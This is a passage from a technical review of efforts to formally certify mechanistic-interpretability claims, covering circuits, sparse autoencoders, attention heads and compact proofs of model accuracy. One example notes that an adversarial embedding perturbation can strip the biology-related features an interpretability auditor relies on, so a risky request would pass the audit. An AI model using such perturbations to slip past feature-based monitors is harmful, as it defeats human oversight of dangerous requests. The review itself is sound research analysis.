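| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

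These percentages leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. If those cases are included, the share of zero-patched CIFAR-10 circuits that held could be from about 32% to 63%. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also kept 91% of the filters, so they explain very little.

The certified digit circuits, by contrast, were smaller than the zero-patched ones (17 neurons compared with 20), probably because the patches came from images almost identical to the original, so each removed neuron kept nearly its own value. If the region contained only the original image, patching would change nothing and even an empty circuit would pass. One minimality run did return an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. A patching certificate over a small region therefore shows that small variations in the removed parts don't matter, but the parts themselves may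 matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues' patches for the Mary-and-John circuit were a harsher test in this respect because they erased the names' roles.

### Tolerance, region size and granularity

For the three classification datasets, the certificates compare only the logit of the correct class. A δ of 2 allows the circuit to change the odds of that class by a factor of about 7.4 (e²) if the other logits stay the same, and a δ of 5 allows a factor of about 148. The certificates don't limit how much the other logits change, so a certified circuit may predict a different class from the network.

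Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on the digit network. When they required every logit to stay within 4 of the network's, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and only 6% of the tested circuits held. When they required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half its original margin, 73% of the tested circuits held. Under this second criterion, the tested circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and the certified ones 12.0, so certified circuits can be more than twice as large.

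A looser tolerance lets the search remove more components. Raising δ from 0.5 to 3 shrank the certified digit circuits from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. A looser tolerance doesn't necessarily make tested circuits more reliable, because the greedy search uses the extra tolerance to remove more components. On TaxiNet, the share of tested circuits that held fell from 32.1% at δ = 0.5 to 6.1% at δ = 1.2, while their average size fell from 6.8 filters to 5.4.

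Larger regions have the opposite effect on size, as the digit network shows at δ = 2:

| ε | Tested circuits that held | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 | 677 s |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 | 1,700 s |

At ε = 0.05, a change of 5% per pixel, the certified circuit includes most of the network. Some of those neurons may be included only because the verifier timed out. But no tested circuit matched the network over changes that large, so small circuits may not be able to do so.

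The choice of components also affects how much a circuit explains. In the three image networks with filters, the search could remove only filters, so every circuit keeps all of the dense layers that follow them, which hold most of the weights. Splitting these layers into neurons would give more detailed explanations but require many more checks. The blocking-set search grows especially fast, because there are 6,579 sets of up to three components among 34, and 62,268 among 72.

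### Follow-up work

The input-robustness experiments all used zero patching, and a proof of agreement under zero patching doesn't show that zero is a good choice of patch. In one comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, among the pairs of circuits that zero patching ranked wrongly, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had held-out performance 11.75 percentage points lower than the other on average.

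Uddin and colleagues certify that disabling the components of a circuit removes one skill and preserves another, for every input in a region. They also prove that no finite, deterministic series of input-output tests can certify that a skill is gone, even if each test depends on the earlier answers. For any list of test points, they can build a network whose skill survives in a narrow gap between the points. One of their edited networks passed 40,401 grid tests and 300 random ones, but a solver still found an input where the skill remained. Such gaps can also arise in ordinary training, though they seem to be rare and tiny in very small networks. A search found three gaps among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, each covering less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space, and none in networks with two or three inputs.

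Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a language model the size of GPT-2 for circuits that exactly match the model's choice of closing quotation mark or bracket. Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it kept all 144 attention heads. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections was wrong on one of 512 prompts.

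These were tests, so to get a proof, Somani replaced an attention head with a short program, retrained only the weights that read from and write to it, and verified a circuit with three connections on 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies only to the rebuilt model. In the original, other components could already do most of the same job. When Somani disabled the two heads the search had first selected, the original model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

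## Can claims about the inside of a language model be certified?

Somani's proof covered only a rebuilt model and a list of prompts. Also in 2026, two groups at the Technical University of Munich tried to prove claims about parts of ordinary pretrained language models over continuous regions. Ladner and Althoff studied the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret a model's activations. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied what attention heads attend to.

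### Which sentences count as nearby?

A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A verifier needs a region of these numbers, and it isn't obvious which region corresponds to "sentences like this one".

Listing the sentences works only for short texts, because ten words with five options each already give nearly ten million combinations. Researchers therefore often use the convex hull of a word's synonyms, which contains their embeddings and every weighted average of them, including many points that no text produces.

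These extra points make proofs harder. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports very loose bounds for text classifiers unless they were trained for verification. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together raised the number of verified examples by up to 33.2%. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the hull by using randomized smoothing, with random synonym swaps as the noise. They could certify the predictions of BERT, a much larger model, against any swap on the list, but the certificate covers the smoothed model's output and nothing inside it.

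*NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between verified regions and real sentences. In its experiments, regions built from rewordings were easier to verify than purely geometric ones and covered new rewordings better. But such a region covers only the rewordings used to build it and whatever lies between them.

### Networks that stand in for part of a model

A language model carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers per token. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. Single MLP neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret.

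A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses the residual stream h as a longer list of features z, then rebuilds h from them:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc),  SAE(h) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ h.

The function φ sets most features to zero. GPT-2's SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times as many as the numbers it encodes. *Position* (2025) explains that having so many features is still useful because only a few can be active at once. These few often match recognisable concepts. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding that input. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

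The labels describe the replacement network, so they describe the model only as far as the two agree. The labels also depend on the training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many features don't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, so a certificate applies to only one trained SAE.

### Do the same features stay active?

Ladner and Althoff first attacked the features without attempting a proof. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word with many meanings from each, and reworded the text before that word at three levels. The lightest replaces one word with a synonym, the next replaces every content word, and the heaviest has a language model rephrase the whole passage.

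They ran the rewordings through the model, recorded the target word's activations at each layer, and found the smallest box containing them. They then used an attack to search the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 strongest features. The table gives the overlap between the old and new lists, averaged over layers, where overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stay, and 0.13 means about 5 do.

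| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight both come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, which is by far the weakest case.

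The attack also finds activation vectors, which may not correspond to any sentence. If two rewordings give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them includes (1, 0), which neither produces. In the paper's leading example, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" activates features for mold growth and molecular biology in Gemma 2 2B. An attack in the region around synonym swaps, such as "somebody" for "someone", removes all four biological features from the top eight, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. But the attack found a vector in that region, and the paper doesn't give a sentence that produces it.

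Real rewordings can also make features inactive, though the evidence comes from samples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. When "her brother's favorite color was" became "her brother's most cherished color was", one feature's rank fell from 128th to 205th, and it dropped out of the active set by a margin of only 0.035.

### A proof for one layer at a time

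A stable list of features would mean little if the replacement network didn't match the model, so Ladner and Althoff also define what it means to match. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to the model on a region H if, for every h in H, no coordinate differs by more than δ:

max |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for an SAE, or max |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for a transcoder TC.

The verifier receives a difference network, which works like Hadad and colleagues' siamese encoding but also subtracts the transcoder's output from the MLP's. Suppose h lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier has bounded the MLP's output within 2h + 1 ± 0.1 and the transcoder's within 1.9h + 1 ± 0.05. If it computes the range of each output separately, the two could differ by as much as 3.1 − (−0.95) = 4.05. If it subtracts the formulas first, the difference is 0.1h ± 0.15, which is at most 0.25 in absolute value.

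The replacement network's size is manageable because it has only one nonlinear layer between two linear ones. The program can bound that layer and then multiply everything into a single 768 × 768 matrix, without storing a set in 24,576 dimensions. Processing one layer took about 1.4 minutes per sentence on a laptop.

The program looks for the smallest δ it can prove by halving δ after each success and doubling it after each failure, then searching between a value that failed and one that succeeded. An attack searches the same box for the largest difference it can find. The true worst case lies between the attack's result and the certified bound.

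For GPT-2's SAE, the certified δ at layer 1 averaged below 1, about the size of the change that the rewordings themselves made to the residual stream. Both limits rose in later layers. The attack also found larger differences there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the trend. Transcoders generally did worse than SAEs because they have to reproduce a computation rather than their input.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the limits were further apart. Its SAE keeps the 32 strongest of 131,072 features, so the verifier has to determine which features could be among those 32. At layer 1, the median limits were 0.06 and 0.23 for one-synonym changes, and 0.19 and 1.94 for full rephrasing. For full rephrasing, the verifier couldn't determine whether 131,037 of the features would be kept.

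### Training for a smaller gap

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE to make it easier to verify. Their training method penalises both the error at the original point and the size of the set of possible errors over the region. The certified δ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

The remaining bound is still very weak. Its median was about 50, while the boxes had a median radius of 0.69. A stand-in that always returned the centre of the box would be wrong by at most the radius, so the certificate allows an error about 70 times the largest error that constant could make on that sentence. A different sentence would need a different constant.

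Retraining can also make the bound worse. In a separate test, every coordinate could vary by the same amount ε:

| ε | Median certified δ, original SAE | Median certified δ, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At ε = 0.01 the region is almost a single point, so most of the 30.4 is probably ordinary error on the original sentence. Retraining seems to make the SAE somewhat less accurate there in exchange for smaller errors further away. The last row is far worse than the results for rewordings, probably because the rewording boxes are narrow in most of their 768 directions.

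The same bounds can prove that some features stay in the top 20. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. For a smaller example, consider the top two of three features, where A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6 and C from 2 to 4. A is guaranteed to stay because only B can reach A's minimum of 5. B isn't guaranteed to stay, since both A and C can reach its minimum of 3.

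After retraining, the program could prove this for only 2 or 3 of the 20 features. It may hold for more of them in practice, because the test assumes that all of a feature's rivals can peak at once. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the SAE. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful account of the model should change when the model's behavior does.

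Each proof covers one layer and holds only if the activations are in that layer's box. The boxes are built from sampled activations, so nobody has proved that a rewording outside the sample would produce activations inside them. To combine the proofs into one for the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the next block's box. Ladner and Althoff propose this as future work and report that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

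### A guarantee for average text

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a different sort of claim, which concerns average text and holds with high probability. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and measure how well it predicts the next token. Their bound on the original model's average loss adds four terms:

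- the loss with the SAE in place;
- the average change in loss that the SAE causes;
- an allowance for text that needs features missing from an earlier sample;
- an allowance for sampling error.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, these terms come to about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits per token, for a total of 7.9. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the bound non-vacuous because guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0 bits, but beating uniform guessing is a very weak test for a language model. With the SAE in place, the model's top choice matched the original's only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that a direct bound on the model's loss, ignoring the SAE, is tighter, at 5.5 bits. The second term is the most informative because it measures what the SAE changes.

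At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the bound would stay above 17.0 bits with any amount of sampled text. At layer 4, the top choices agreed less than 1% of the time. This may partly reflect the test, which kept the same number of features at every layer regardless of the rule the SAE's designers had used.

Later layers did better in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments and worse in Ladner and Althoff's, but the two groups measured different things. Ladner and Althoff bound the largest error in any coordinate at the layer itself, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the effect on predictions, where an early error has more layers to grow through. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked errors forward through Llama, the early reconstructions were less accurate to begin with, and their errors were amplified more. In GPT-2 small, depth made much less difference to their bound.

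### Certifying where an attention head looks

Attention heads don't need a replacement network, because their weights already show where they look. For each token, a head gives every available position a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues try to certify three claims over a small region around the embeddings:

- **Top target:** the same position always gets the largest weight.
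- **Attention mass:** a chosen set of positions always gets at least a stated share of the weight.
- **Entropy:** the spread of the weights, −Σ sⱼ log sⱼ, stays within stated limits.

Suppose a verifier has shown that the weight s₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, s₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and s₃ between 0.1 and 0.3. These bounds alone don't prove that s₁ > s₂, since both could be 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1. Since s₁ is at least 0.5 and s₃ is at least 0.1, s₂ can be at most 0.4, so s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least 0.1.

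The same constraint limits the other two quantities. The combined weight on positions 1 and 2 is at least 0.7, because the weight on position 3 is at most 0.3. The entropy ranges from 0.80 at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to 1.04 at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Without bounds on the weights, the entropy over three positions could be anywhere from 0 to 1.10.

For the top target, the method can skip softmax, which never changes the order of the scores, and directly bound the difference between two scores. Each score is the product of a query from the current token and a key from another position, and the scores being compared share the same query. If the query is a number q between 1 and 2 and the keys are 3 and 2, the scores range from 3 to 6 and from 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, but the first score is always higher by exactly q, which is at least 1.

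Zhang and colleagues used this method to re-examine heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2 small's first layer. Wang and colleagues had identified both as heads that detect the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task. The last three columns show how often the method certified the top target on 60 prompts for that task.

| Head | Expected pattern on unaltered prompts | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
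| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Head 0.1 already missed the expected pattern on 24 unaltered prompts, so their description of this split as invisible to ordinary inspection is an overstatement. The certificates also show that even the head's successes are fragile, or at least that the method can't prove they are robust.

For a circuit, they require every head to keep its top target at the same time. The pair 0.1 and 0.10 passed on one prompt of 60 at the smallest radius and none at the larger ones. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which they chose for their stability, passed on 60, 60 and 54 prompts at the three radii, from smallest to largest. With head 0.9 added, the counts were 60, 59 and 45. This guarantee covers each head's top target, but not what information the head passes on or whether later layers use it. Unlike Hadad and colleagues' guarantee, it doesn't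 compare the circuit's output with the model's.

A stable attention head may not matter to the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny two-head model to find a marked token, and the model could work without the more stable head. The less stable head tracked the token as its position changed.

Later layers are harder to certify. The table compares the share of top targets that the method certified with the share that survived an attack. The second share should be an upper limit on the first.

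| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each input took about 45 minutes. The results for this model come from three inputs, except the third-layer result, which comes from one.

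### Does "certified" mean proved?

The regions in most of these tests are too small to contain another sentence. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each token in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to its nearest neighbour, and the smallest distance was 0.030. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of that distance, and 1% to 2% of the median distance. They didn't repeat the measurement for GPT-2, which they used for their main results. The certificates could matter if an attacker can alter embeddings directly, but someone typing a prompt can't make changes that small.

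The method also accepts other regions. In one test on BERT-tiny's first layer, Zhang and colleagues used a region containing five real paraphrases of equal length. This region was up to 3,500 times wider than the usual one. One attention head kept a certified top target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other did so in 0% to 57%.

A more serious problem affects every result beyond the first layer. To reach a later layer, the method approximates the earlier ones with a linear function around the original input and adds a remainder to cover the error. For a proof, the remainder must be at least as large as the true error everywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the remainder from 30 sampled points and multiply by a safety factor. For eight GPT-2 tokens, the space they sample from has 6,144 dimensions.

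The first factor used for GPT-2's predictions, 1.5, produced two false certificates, where an attack changed a prediction that the method had certified. After the factor was raised to 2, attacks found no false certificates among 450 combinations of input and radius, including the BERT-tiny tests. But attacks can miss false certificates, and the combinations use only 150 different inputs, including the GPT-2 inputs used to tune the factor.

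The method is sound only if its estimate of the remainder is above the true error. The paper argues that this holds because a proven formula for the remainder always gives a larger value than the estimate. But the formula gives an upper limit on the error, and an estimate below that limit could also be below the true error.

Some first-layer results look wrong too, even though they don't use the sampled remainder. For attention mass in GPT-2 small at ε = 0.001, the method certified 95.4% of 480 cases, but only 89.0% of the 480 survived the attack. If both figures measure the same property, at least 31 certificates are false. At ε = 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%, which would make at least 195 false. A successful attack on a certified case would refute the certificate, but Zhang and colleagues present the gap as a strength of their method because it certifies attention in cases where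 the attack disrupts it.

The top-target results for the first layer have neither problem, so the split between heads 0.1 and 0.10 is proven, but only within a very small region. The later-layer results are sampled estimates with no stated chance of error, which is the weakest kind of assurance. Using the proven formula would turn them into certificates, but in tests on a small four-layer model, the formula's remainder was at least 75 times larger than the estimate, so the method would probably certify far fewer cases.

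## Can understanding a mechanism shorten a proof about the model?

The certificates for circuits, replacement networks and attention heads cover small regions around chosen inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves that a network answers correctly on at least a stated share of all possible inputs for a task. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This takes no understanding of the network, but most tasks have far too many inputs. Gross and colleagues reason that someone who knows how the network works should be able to check fewer cases. The length of the proof then measures how much of the network's behavior the explanation accounts for.

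### A bound that holds even if the explanation is wrong

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network M of the given design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Researchers write the argument once, then run C on a particular network to complete the proof for that network. The run is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound by the network's true accuracy.

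Because the argument covers all possible weights, a wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false. Suppose the explanation is that a network ignores the order of its inputs. The program uses the weights to calculate the most that order could hurt an answer, rather than assuming it has no effect, and counts the answer as correct only if it would still be correct in that worst case.

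Gross and colleagues compare this to patching, but with worst-case values. Their "pessimal" ablation replaces the parts outside the explanation with whichever possible values most harm the model's answer. If the answer is still correct, the explained parts are enough to produce it.

The interesting proofs lie between two extremes. One is a program that always returns 0, which takes no work and gives a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy, but provides no information about the network. The other is running the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy.

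A bound on accuracy covers the whole task, but only on average, so a network with a proven accuracy of 95% could still be wrong on 5% of inputs. Hadad and colleagues' circuit certificates hold for every input in the small regions they cover.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all for comparison. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

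The head works by attending mostly to the larger numbers and copying what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 48, 30, 10, the number 50 therefore gets about 92% of the attention. The position of each number has only a small effect on the output, as does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head. Removing the effect of position on attention left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

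**The brute-force proof** uses none of this. It runs the network on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

**The cubic proof** relies on how the head combines numbers. In the sequence 50, 20, 35, 10, for example, each number raises or lowers the difference between the output score of the right answer, 50, and that of a given wrong answer. Softmax divides all of these contributions by the same positive total, which can't change the sign of the difference, so a plain sum with one term per number determines which answer scores higher.

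Suppose 20 contributes −1 to this sum and 35 contributes −3. Replacing 20 with a second 35 changes their combined contribution from −4 to −6, which makes the right answer do worse against this wrong answer. If the right answer still wins on 50, 35, 35, 10, it must also win on the original sequence. For another wrong answer, 20 may lower the sum more than 35 does, and we then check 50, 20, 20, 10 instead. If the network is right on both simpler sequences, it is also right on 50, 20, 35, 10.

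The program therefore needs to check only sequences made of the maximum, the last number and copies of one other number. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of these three values, which is why the proof is called cubic. The program also assumes the most harmful order for each combination. This only slightly lowers the accuracy it can prove, because position hardly matters. It calculates tables of the attention scores and output effects once, then looks values up instead of running the network each time. The check takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

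**The sub-cubic proofs** don't check every combination of three values. A number well below the maximum gets very little attention, whatever the last number is, so the program can use the most harmful small number in place of the one actually present. It also uses the worst case for the direct path, which varies little with the last number.

This cuts the computation by another factor of 16, to about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these proofs guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. Much of the loss probably comes from sequences in which another number is just below the maximum. That number gets a substantial share of the attention, and the program may have to count the sequence as wrong. For example, a program that counted as wrong every sequence with a number 1 to 5 below the maximum could prove an accuracy of at most 72%.

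Half of the 70.2% also depends on a piece of algebra. When a program finds the worst case for each part of a network separately, the two worst cases may be incompatible. Suppose two parts of a score both depend on whether the maximum is A or B:

| Maximum | First part | Second part | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 or 11 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |

The total is never below 10, but bounding each part separately gives only 0, because it combines the first part's lowest value, 0 under A, with the second part's lowest value, 0 under B. Moving the second part's average for each maximum (10.5 under A, 0.5 under B) into the first part raises the bound to 10. The first part is then 10.5 in both cases, and the remainder of the second is at least −0.5. This works well when the second part depends mainly on the maximum, which the researchers can learn from the mechanism. Without this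 step, the sub-cubic proof uses about the same number of operations but guarantees only 34.9%.

The savings grow quickly with sequence length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with about 99.5% measured by sampling.

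Random testing is still a better way to estimate accuracy, because the number of samples it needs doesn't grow with sequence length. But a sample gives no guarantee about the sequences outside it. The program bounds accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so researchers can also bound accuracy when some groups are more common than in training.

### How much does a proof leave unexplained?

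Gross and colleagues also count the values the program has to calculate because the explanation doesn't supply them. They call this count the proof's unexplained dimensionality. For example, a table that assigns two numbers to each of 64 inputs adds 128 to the count.

The brute-force proof treats the network as one table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ values (about a billion). The cubic proof splits the network into five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 (about 2¹⁴). Some sub-cubic proofs replace part of a table with a simple pattern, which lowers the count further.

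| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |

The last row relies on the attention table having nearly the same pattern in every row, because the score depends on the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number. This doesn't reduce the number of operations here, but it would for a network with a much larger vocabulary. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained across their 102 proof strategies. This partly follows from how the measure is defined, since calculating more values takes more operations.

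To test whether faithfulness matters when proof length is fixed, they compared networks using the same kind of proof. They measured faithfulness by how many times stronger the main pattern in the attention table was than the next largest one, and the average ratio was about 620. In the strategy with the clearest trend, each increase of 100 in this ratio went with about two more percentage points of tightness, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. This confirms that the bound depends on the quality of the explanation. The direction of the trend is expected, because the program makes an allowance for whatever the main pattern leaves out, and the allowance is smaller when less is left out.

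Across all the strategies together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. The understanding shortens the proof, but each simplification loses some detail. So comparing explanations by their bounds is fair only if the proofs are of similar length.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

Compact proofs can also help to decide between rival explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed different mechanisms for the same kind of network, which learns to combine two elements of a mathematical group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) turns Stander and colleagues' explanation and a new one into proofs. Its main example is the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements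 and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons fall into families, each using a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which the rearrangements permute among themselves. If a network follows this pattern exactly, its score for a candidate answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the right answer, z = xy, this expression is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. The right answer therefore gets the same score for every pair, and the wrong answers share the same 119 scores, so if such a network is right on one pair, it is right on all of them, by the same margin.

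A trained network follows the pattern only approximately, so their program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair, it bounds how much the differences between the idealised and trained networks could reduce that lead.
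4. It counts the pairs for which some lead must remain.

For example, if the lead is 5 and the differences could reduce it by at most 4, the trained network must be right. The only part of the explanation that the program uses is a label for each neuron. If the labels were false, the idealised network would be far from the trained one, and the bound would therefore be low.

Among 100 networks trained on S₅, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average bound was 50.4%, because most networks had a bound either near 100% or at 0%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. A program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Their explanation identifies groups of inputs to which a neuron responds equally, but it doesn't specify many details of how the neurons' outputs combine, so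 that program had to assume the worst case for all of them.

### Adding numbers by approximating an integral

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP, and MLPs are harder to compress because each neuron's ReLU can switch on or off. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, using a few frequencies k. Before the MLP, the network computes waves with the angle k(a + b)/2, which the MLP then has to double. Earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling only by testing every input.

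Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the 512 neurons together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the network gives that answer a high score.

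This explanation leads to a standard way of bounding the error. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2, which is linear and easy to handle, and |x|/2. For the second part, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so if a rectangle has the right height at one point, its error at any other point is at most twice the distance between them. The program adds up these errors and includes an allowance for neurons whose angles don't quite fit the pattern. Its running time depends on the number of neurons, and it never runs the network on any pair of numbers.

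For the four frequencies in their main network, the proven bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. One reason for the gap is that rectangles that are too large partly cancel out ones that are too small, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate how much. The bound also applies to only one part of the MLP's output and doesn't prove how often the network gives the right answer.

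Yip and colleagues call any bound below 100% non-vacuous, but a naive bound already gives 85%, so the improvement over 85% is more convincing. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks and found that 100 of them had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the integral was a good approximation for 295 of them. The median bound for those 295 frequencies was 40%, less than half the naive figure.

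### Building a proof from a crosscoder

Researchers had to work out a mechanism and write an argument by hand for all of these proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a procedure that could apply to any network with a crosscoder. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The paper's main experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories.

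The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If the final error is small, the model's output must be close to the crosscoder's reconstruction, and the program can measure directly how far that reconstruction is from the right answer.

The new error arises partly because features affect each other inside a layer. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from feature A and −1 from feature B. Its output is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, but applying ReLU to each feature separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. To keep the calculation short, the proof uses only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron, which the paper calls the dominant feature. Here that gives ReLU(3) = 3, an error of 1. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the combined size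 of the contributions left out.

The paper turns this error into a measure of interaction. If feature i is dominant at a neuron, its interaction with another feature j is

|j's contribution to the neuron| × (size of the neuron's output weights) / N,

where N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. The measure is cheap to calculate, but "interaction" is a slightly misleading name. If A contributes 3 and B contributes 1, the neuron outputs 4, exactly what the features would give separately. They don't interact at all, but the measure still counts B's contribution, because the proof leaves it out.

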